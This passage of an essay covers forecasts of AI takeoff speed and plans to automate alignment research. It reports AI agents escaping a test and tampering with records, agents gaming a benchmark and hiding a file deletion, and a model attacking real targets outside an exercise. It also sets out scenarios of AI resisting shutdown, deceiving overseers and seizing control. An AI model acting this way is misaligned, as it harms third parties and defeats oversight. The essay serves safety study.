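A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive covers both the rest of the window and the takeoff that follows. Either could be short while the other is long. Forecasters rarely predict when AI will cross the threshold itself. Most predict the date of full automation or a milestone close to it, and AI could cross the threshold earlier, later or never.

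### Dates for the end of the window

The simplest forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon. Anthropic reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has been about three months since 2024, compared with seven months before then, and extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do projects that take a person several months.

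A three-month project takes one person about 500 hours. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by April 2026, so five more doublings would be enough to reach 500 hours. That would happen in July 2027 if the horizon doubled every three months, in December 2027 if it doubled every four, and in March 2029 if progress slowed to the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

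These dates are for AI succeeding half the time on tasks like those METR tests. Ord points out that METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and that METR does not use them to estimate longer horizons. He compares the time horizon to how long a machine runs before it fails. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that AI never failed at this kind of task, and it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does. Naam's time horizons for real work inside AI companies are minutes long, which is another reason not to treat a date for months-long tasks as a date for full automation.

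Anthropic has also begun to measure automation directly. According to Chan and colleagues, it reported that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At that rate, the share would reach 100 percent within months, but the last tasks are likely to be the hardest.

The best-known scenario with dates is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises its stages. AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then runs open-ended research programmes by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow.

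By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario, expected a longer window. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. That milestone is close to full automation. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, after METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought the milestone would probably be reached in 2027. They judged that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

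They based the new date on several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
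| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all of them use figures from one company, so an error in those figures would affect most of the dates. The full model gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues also require it to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

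Cotra's "naive extrapolation" has superintelligence arriving within a year of November 2026, a period that would have to include both the rest of the window and the whole takeoff.

The extrapolation assumes that each speed-up leads to another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of experiment compute might still prevent this. METR's result is evidence against the most extreme version of this view, but it does not test the more moderate version, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. In earlier work, Davidson roughly estimated that a superintelligent AI researcher is six years of ordinary progress beyond full automation. If compute limits progress to four times the old pace, the takeoff would last at least a year and a half. The extrapolation also starts from a measurement that could be well off, since METR would not be surprised if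 the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3.

Davidson argues that METR's findings are stronger evidence for a short window than for a fast takeoff. Each gain in AI capability turned out to add much more research labour than he had expected, which brings full automation closer. But for progress to keep accelerating afterwards, the extra labour must also produce more research, which he became only slightly more confident about, and the research must produce better AI, which he became a bit more confident about. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way".

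Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with his earlier case for a usable window. He had argued that AI would be useful for research well before it transformed the pace of research, so the window could have opened years ago and still be about to close. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

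### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about these questions in August and September 2025, out of 182 people they had invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and the other five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Seventeen people described much the same route to automated research, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then needs less and less direction. They disagreed about whether steady improvement would be enough. Most of those at the leading companies thought it would, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen people distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

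The interviewees were more doubtful about what would happen after that. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in eleven interviews and data in five. But only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

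The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased results, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take such jobs, and their employers want to impress investors. Academics described a culture in which people who talk about an intelligence explosion can look like cranks. The sample was also small and not random, and people with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to take part.

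The evidence so far supports the company researchers on the length of the window. One of them planned on task lengths doubling every four months, and thought 40-hour tasks were about five doublings, or 20 months, away. More than three of those doublings had happened by April 2026. The doubts about explosive growth concern the takeoff and are still untested.

### A takeoff in 17 months or a slowdown over 12 years

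Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They use the equation in which software improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where *A* is software quality, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of how fast software alone improves the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then take

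4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Swapping the two exponents, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, lowers *r* from 1.39 to 0.72 and makes each doubling 31 percent longer than the last. An *r* of 0.72 is at about the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's credible interval for computer vision and well inside their interval for reinforcement learning. The table gives the months since full automation.

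| Software quality compared with the start | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 32 times | 14 | 22.5 | 41 |
| 128 times | 16 | 31.5 | 82 |
| 512 times | 17 | 40.5 | 150 |

In the last column, software takes twelve and a half years to become 512 times as good, and by the end it is improving at less than a tenth of its original pace. AI has fully automated research in this case but has not crossed the threshold, so there is no takeoff. The first doubling takes the same time in every column, so observers would have little warning of which case they were in.

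The speed also depends on λ and β separately, and the estimate of 1.40 for λ may well be too high. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

The calculation could also overestimate these times. It starts from today's pace of research, but full automation would add an enormous workforce almost at once. If that alone made research four times as fast, every figure in the table would fall to a quarter, with 17 months becoming about four and 150 months about 38.

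### How much progress a takeoff would bring

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include this initial jump. Their model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses to check safety. Three main parameters determine the result:

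- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when the company deploys these systems. They use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how far AI can improve before no better software is possible. They put it at 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

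They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years did. In about 40 percent of runs, three years of progress took four months or less. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, from the first version of ChatGPT.

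With every parameter set to its median, most of the first year's progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Software had been doubling every three months, by their measure, so the speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The second takes 97 percent as long as the first, so progress barely accelerates. After about eight doublings, they start to lengthen again because *r* falls as software nears its limits. Even so, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which is six and a half years of software progress at the old pace. That equals just over three years of overall AI progress, since they assume that better software had supplied only half of past progress.

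A company could therefore see very fast progress without crossing the threshold. With *r* starting at 0.72 and the other parameters at their medians, the same formula gives about a year and a half of overall progress in the first year, though the pace falls throughout.

Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs involve a lot of judgement. To estimate *r*, they began with a figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements after the main training run. They then cut it to 1.7 because computing power would stop growing, and to 1.2 because good ideas should be harder to find by 2030. Without the adjustment for more capable models, which doubled the figure, *r* would be below 1. The distance to the limits is even less certain, because they estimated it partly by guessing how much more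 efficiently a machine could learn than a person.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast is slower than the one behind *AI 2027*, which had a median of eight months from superhuman coding to a superintelligent AI researcher. AI would then need five more months to become superintelligent at every cognitive task. Davidson and Houlden treat superhuman coding as roughly equivalent to full automation. They estimate that those 13 months would contain ten years of progress, and they give about a 20 percent chance to anything faster.

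### Generation time and training runs

In the 17-month calculation, each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into the two months after the ninth, so the curve of progress rises toward a vertical asymptote, a line it never crosses. Nobody expects infinite progress, but it is unclear how far real progress could follow such a curve.

Ord argues that whether AI progress could approach a vertical asymptote depends on generation time, the time it takes to produce each successor system. AI improves in steps, because a system's improvements can't help with the next round until its successor is ready. If each step takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. But if steps can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite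 gain. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not approach a vertical asymptote.

Ord proves that growth approaches a vertical asymptote only if capability has no upper limit and the steps shorten quickly enough that their total time is finite. Suppose the first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The steps become arbitrarily short, but the first ten take about 2.9 years, the first hundred about 5.2, and the total grows without limit. How much capability each step adds makes little difference.

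The length of training runs is a problem for the fastest forecasts. If every generation needs its own main training run, and each run still takes three months or more, a company can produce at most four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers think. The ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace with three-month runs, each new model would have to be about 64 times as good as the last. The 13 months in *AI 2027* would leave time for only four runs.

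One way around this is to train an existing model further, which takes less time than starting again. Another is to use better methods to shorten the run. A method that needs a tenth of the computing power could produce the same model in nine days instead of three months, or a much better model in three months, but a company can't have the full benefit of both. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of software quality. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57 percent with this adjustment and 56 percent without it. However, this version assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, which is itself in doubt.

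Ord expects generation time to have some minimum. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a fixed model in seconds, but he thinks such changes would soon stop producing gains unless the model itself improved. New chip-making technology can take decades to develop. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while generation time fell, continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate once it reached its minimum, and then level off near some limit of the technology.

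A takeoff with a minimum generation time can still be fast by human standards. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Lengthening the window deliberately

All these forecasts assume that companies keep going as fast as they can. Anthropic writes that the future also depends on "what we choose to do". Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. They add that China could probably steal the method for training one. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

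Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare ways to limit automated research. A government could let a company continue only if it monitored its AI researchers well enough, or could cap how much its models' capabilities increased in a given period. It could also oversee the data centres that run automated research and be ready to pause particular projects there. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, whose companies would have to comply, helped write the paper, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

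A pause before the threshold lengthens the window, but it might shorten the takeoff if companies kept buying chips during the pause, because they could then run more AI researchers when it ended. A cap on the rate of improvement would lengthen the takeoff. In the table above, a cap that held software to its original pace would move a company from the first column to the second, so 512-fold better software would take about 40 months instead of 17.

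Rivals are the most obvious difficulty. A company or country that slows down alone lengthens its own window, but a rival's AI may cross the threshold first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop tools for verifying that others are keeping to an agreement, and to do so before they need an agreement. They also warn that a government could abuse its power to slow AI development by exempting a favoured company, and that delay would postpone medical cures and other benefits.

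Compliance would be hard to verify, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that making people prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". Inspectors can find a large data centre, but software research can run on computers that a company already owns, alongside its ordinary work. It would also be hard to define what to forbid. A ban on self-improvement could cover routine changes that make code run faster. A limit on a particular test score would be easy to check but might have little to do with the danger. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, which would make violations harder to see.

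Five interviewees preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits because they did not trust anyone to choose the right limit in advance. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. A government could use these reports to see how long it had before the next model, though they would not slow anything down.

The interviewees also worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, an agreement that took a year to negotiate would arrive after ten years' worth of progress at the present pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare their limits during the window and activate them when there is enough evidence to justify it.

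## How alignment work before the threshold differs from work after it

A longer window helps only if alignment researchers can use it for work that would be harder later. Before the threshold, they mostly study one model at a time and have months to correct mistakes before the next model. Afterwards, they would depend on AI systems for most of the research, and a mistake in one system could affect every system it helped to build.

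| | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | People, with AI doing a growing share | Mostly AI, with people reviewing |
| What researchers can test | Models whose behaviour people can mostly judge | Stand-ins for how a stronger system would behave if it could do serious harm |
| Correcting errors | People can usually fix the model and try again | One bad failure could leave people unable to fix anything |
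| Time between generations | Months | Possibly weeks or less |
| What has to be aligned | The next model | The process by which models keep making models |

These changes need not happen together, since acceleration could become self-sustaining before or after full automation.

### From checking a model to trusting a process

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe how the division of labour between people and AI agents might change. Early on, the agents try to improve scores that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models, while people decide what the results mean. Later, the agents invent new measures and lines of research, and write more of the safety assessments. People then act more like a funding body that judges the results of its grants. Chan and colleagues warn that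 people who no longer do the research could lose the expertise they need to notice problems in it.

Researchers can still catch much of the misalignment in current models, because these models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. This advantage may already be shrinking, since Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Researchers can't test a system capable of catastrophic harm by giving it the opportunity to cause that harm. They have to use honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, then judge how much the results reveal about the stronger system.

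An incident in July 2026 shows how people can learn from errors while AI is still fairly easy to stop. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Investigators still reconstructed the events, and developers could use the findings to improve their safeguards. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents might keep running outside their developer's computers, where people would struggle to contain them.

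Shorter generations leave less time to act on such findings. Suppose a thorough safety study of a new model takes six weeks. If a company produces a model every three months, it can use the results in the next one. If it produces one every two weeks, three more generations will exist by the time the study ends. AI could also make the study faster, so the important quantity is the amount of alignment research per generation.

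A safety study also has to answer a different question. If a model will only serve customers, the company has to judge whether that model is safe. If the model will also do alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues point out that the company must judge whether people can check this research well enough to assess the next model. A model with no hostile aims could fail this requirement by being careless with evidence.

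### How a flaw passes to successors

AI systems help make their successors by generating training data, filtering it and scoring other models' attempts. Suppose a model tends to overstate its results. If it also grades training examples for its successor, it may give high marks to write-ups that overstate results. It then unintentionally teaches its successor to do the same.

A narrow flaw can also become a broader one. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. An AI researcher that produced sloppy training data might therefore do more damage than the sloppiness alone would suggest.

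Flaws can spread through measurements as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents eventually to invent their own measures of alignment, and any fault in a measure would affect all the research that tries to improve the score. If a measure of honesty counted only false statements, for example, developers could train generation after generation of models that scored well but misled people by leaving things out.

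Ord warns that a misaligned system might also deliberately corrupt its successors. Chan and colleagues raise the same risk but cite no case of it. Anthropic describes a more gradual possibility, in which the rare misalignment in today's models becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation.

Small risks of losing alignment compound over generations. If each generation independently has a 99 percent chance of staying aligned, the chance that twenty generations all do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. If the chance for each generation is 95 percent, the chance for all twenty falls to about 36 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping alignment through twenty generations, a company would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time at each step.

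Alignment outcomes in successive generations are probably not independent, because a company would probably use much the same alignment method each time. Success with one generation is therefore evidence that the method will work on the next. Suppose there is an even chance that the method always works and an even chance that it works only 90 percent of the time. The first generation keeps its alignment with probability 0.95, and twenty generations in a row do so with probability 0.56, compared with 0.36 if the outcomes were independent.

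That evidence could suddenly become worthless if a new generation of models gained an ability that the method did not allow for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a system learned to do this, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a failure. If a check between generations catches and repairs four failures in five, the chance of keeping alignment rises from 0.95 to 0.99 per generation, and from 0.36 to 0.82 over twenty generations. A second check that caught four in five of the failures the first one missed would raise the twenty-generation figure to 0.96, but two copies of the same model might well miss the same failures.

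Restoring alignment after it has been lost also helps. Suppose people don't check alignment between generations, but once it is lost they have an even chance of restoring it in each later generation. The probability that the current generation is aligned then settles at about 0.91. This works only as long as people can overrule a misaligned system. If the system could block every repair, the probability would keep falling, as in the original calculation.

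### The plan to use AI for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to automate much of this work. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on aligning superintelligence. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

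*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues), the team's best-known paper, used a weak language model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The strong model usually outperformed its supervisor but did worse than when it was trained on correct answers. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said the team had at times struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on automating alignment research.

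Carlsmith argues that people don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence without help from AI, and should aim first for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. It could do expert-level research far faster than human experts. People could also keep supervising it, so they would not have to give up all responsibility for the research.

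The plan could fail if the AI systems secretly sabotaged research or withheld good work, or if companies didn't give it enough time or computing power. But Carlsmith pays most attention to how people would know whether the research was any good, which would be a problem even with well-meaning AI.

Some alignment research produces a score, such as how often a model cheats, and AI can work on improving it. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where no single score settles a question but experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people have to rely on an argument before any experiment or proof can test it. One example is deciding whether an overall safety strategy has overlooked a danger. People have a poor record of agreeing on such questions, as in philosophy.

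He therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists in other specialties, who can't judge string theory directly, would then try to reach those results with the model's help. If some way of questioning the model reliably led them to the right answer, it might also help alignment researchers judge work beyond their expertise.

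### Why research that is hard to check is hard to hand over

People can train AI to produce more good research if they can tell it from bad research, but if they can't, the same training teaches AI to produce research that looks good. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval could remove those 90 and leave the other 10, and the reviewers would then find nothing wrong with the model's work.

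Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do, and so reveal to the model being tested that the researchers were looking for deception. Reviewers may also have far more work to read and less time for each piece.

A safety assessment has to combine many such results, and their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could pass them all half the time. The assessment could then be badly wrong even though each study reported its own uncertainty correctly. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share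 assumptions.

Most sciences recover from such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. In alignment, however, people might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI must do the hard-to-check parts of alignment research reliably the first time.

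Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because the research only has to match that of top human experts, whose work other experts can often evaluate. This argument is good for experiments, which people can repeat, but less convincing for the final judgement that a system is safe, because experts disagree about which conceptual work is good and have few past cases to learn from.

### An automated alignment researcher in practice

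In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested the plan on the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The strong model had to learn from a weaker model's judgements about which of two chatbot replies was better. If the weak model were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct training answers, a method that got the strong model to 70 percent would close half the performance gap. Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent for two people.

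The two people adjusted four existing methods. The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel on their own ideas and shared what they found. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few ideas. They progressed faster and reached a higher score when people gave each agent a different direction.

The methods did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming without changing their main parts. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code. They also tried a method that had closed 78 percent of the gap on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out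 the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

The agents also found ways to cheat. Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was right. In the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak model's judgements. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, so the 97 percent figure may partly reflect adjustment to that particular test. The results on other subjects are a better guide to what the agents discovered.

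A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave automated researchers a wider range of problems. The automated researchers had to reduce ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced these faults. For deception, the best method also beat ideas from experienced researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times as large, so transfer to larger models is possible. But people had again chosen problems with a clear score, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI's ability to do conceptual research.

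### How often AI agents cheat

Companies would need to check the research even if every system were about as trustworthy as today's best models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

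The last column of the table shows how these rates would add up if a research project used ten runs, each with the same independent chance of cheating.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent | 8 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent | 57 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent | 87 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

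At the lowest rate, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a day would still have about 80 daily cases of cheating to find. Real research may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The test also doesn't count honest mistakes, which are the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues, so a company using the best model would still need people to check its methods and conclusions.

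### Whether the same labour speeds up capabilities more

Critics of the plan expect the same AI labour to speed up capabilities research at least as much as alignment research. Suppose AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. A capability gain that used to take a year now takes three months, and in that time alignment researchers do work that used to take six months. They therefore get half as much done per capability gain as before.

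Capabilities research may well benefit more than alignment research, because companies can measure its progress with benchmarks and revenue, and can try again if a training run fails. The two also overlap. A method that scores well in Wen and colleagues' experiment gets better performance out of a strong model, so it could make AI more capable as well as easier to supervise.

Carlsmith replies that cheating and flattery spoil capabilities research too, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to solve these problems. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, each training run took less than two hours, whereas the main run for a leading model can take months. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much AI labour can speed up capabilities research, alignment research might have more room to accelerate. That advantage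 would shrink if researchers had to rerun the early stages of training in many ways to learn how to prevent misalignment.

Companies also decide how much AI labour to devote to alignment research and how much to capabilities research. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its 2023 alignment team, but by Leike's account the team still ran short at times. Carlsmith wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities while they automate alignment research, since he doesn't assume that alignment research will keep up by itself. Ideally, they would do this while AI is very useful for safety but people can still contain it.

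## Whether alignment found before the threshold holds after it

Carlsmith's plan assumes that alignment work done with weaker AI systems will still be useful once stronger ones exist. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect most of it to fail just when people need it. They argue that AI abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations in which developers trained them, but that alignment will not. Nobody can safely rehearse the dangerous period that follows, and the first serious failure in it may leave no chance to try again.

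### The sharp left turn

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn", which the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines as a scenario in which an AI system's capabilities generalise across many domains while its earlier alignment properties fail to. Capabilities and alignment properties generalise if they keep working in situations unlike those in training.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects some team to build a system that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats. Humans similarly reached the moon with brains that had not evolved to build rockets.

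Soares thinks abilities spread because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning. If a system wrongly predicts that a bridge will stand, the collapse corrects it. No event corrects a wrong goal in this way, because a goal is not a prediction. He therefore expects training to pull systems toward good reasoning whatever their starting point, with no comparable pull toward what people want.

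He also expects alignment to become harder to maintain as systems become more capable. A system can pursue almost any aim better if nobody shuts it down. Developers can train a weak system to accept shutdown, but a system that is better at working out consequences will find more reasons to avoid it.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI in games and simulations. Its systems follow instructions in plain English, let designated characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more general. It keeps what it learned about avoiding wishful thinking, because that is useful for any aim, but it starts to resist shutdown and deceive the staff when doing so helps.

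Soares does not tie the turn to recursive self-improvement, so alignment could fail during the window, while people still do much of the research. It could also hold past the threshold and fail later. Evidence about whether AI has crossed the threshold doesn't show whether the turn has happened.

### Before and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, divides AI development into a time before any system could kill everyone and a time after. In the first period, engineers can study failures and fix them. The book compares the second period to the flight of a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repair. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the phrase "first critical try" for the first time that alignment has to work on a system this dangerous.

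Behaviour could change suddenly at that point, as in Yudkowsky's example of a system that waits until it can hide everything. Suppose a misaligned system would try to take control only if it had more than an even chance of success. The first generation has a 5 percent chance, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points with each later generation. The first ten generations do nothing alarming, and the eleventh, with a 55 percent chance, tries to take control. The ten good results would accurately describe how those systems behaved but give no warning of the attempt.

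The start of the "after" period depends on people's defences as well as on AI, as does the upper edge of Carlsmith's sweet spot. Udell thinks the escape of even a roughly human-level system could be irreversible, which would put the dividing line close to present abilities.

### If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last

The usual reply is that abilities will improve gradually, without jumps, so an alignment method that worked on one generation of models should usually work on the next, slightly stronger one. If the method starts to fail, the early failures should be small enough to repair.

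Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (2022) that even an apparent jump may give warning. For example, if a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a system that gets 90 percent of steps right completes it 12 percent of the time, and one that gets 99 percent right completes it 82 percent of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a leap, which they would have seen coming if they had also measured single steps.

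Time would also help. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a commenter estimated that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look a third as likely, lowering an estimate of 60 percent, for example, to 20 percent.

The pessimists answer that even slow progress eventually crosses the gap, so methods developed before it still have to work after it. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the gap as the difference between cases where people can learn from failure and a case where "failure kills the observer".

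That is right, but gradual progress also gives misaligned systems many chances to make mistakes. Every copy of the system in the example above has to judge its prospects correctly. If one copy in a thousand were overconfident and a company ran 10,000 copies, about ten would make an attempt that people could still stop. How much this helps depends on what the company does next. If it only trains the model until the attempts stop, it may eliminate careless attempts without removing the intention behind them.

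### If training shapes aims and abilities together

Others argue that something does pull a system's aims in the right direction. Language models get their abilities and understanding of human values from much the same text, so a model that learns bioengineering probably also learns which uses of it people would consider monstrous.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the argument that alignment might generalise farther than capabilities because judging an action is often easier than carrying it out. For example, someone who could never engineer a virus can still tell that releasing one would be wrong.

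Soares answers that a system can know what people value without caring about it. He wrote in 2022 that language models' success on moral questions was not much evidence either way, and predicted that systems before the turn would keep improving on alignment tests while the real difficulty remained.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 supports the distinction, at least in one setting. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said,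 when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about who supervises the learning. If people keep correcting a system, they can correct its aims along with its work. If it learns by itself, it can improve its abilities by noticing when its ideas don't fit together or don't match the world, but that process gives it no information about what people want. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. His distinction matters here because full automation would move AI research from supervised toward autonomous learning, so good results under close supervision are weaker evidence about what happens afterward.

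### If the methods carry over

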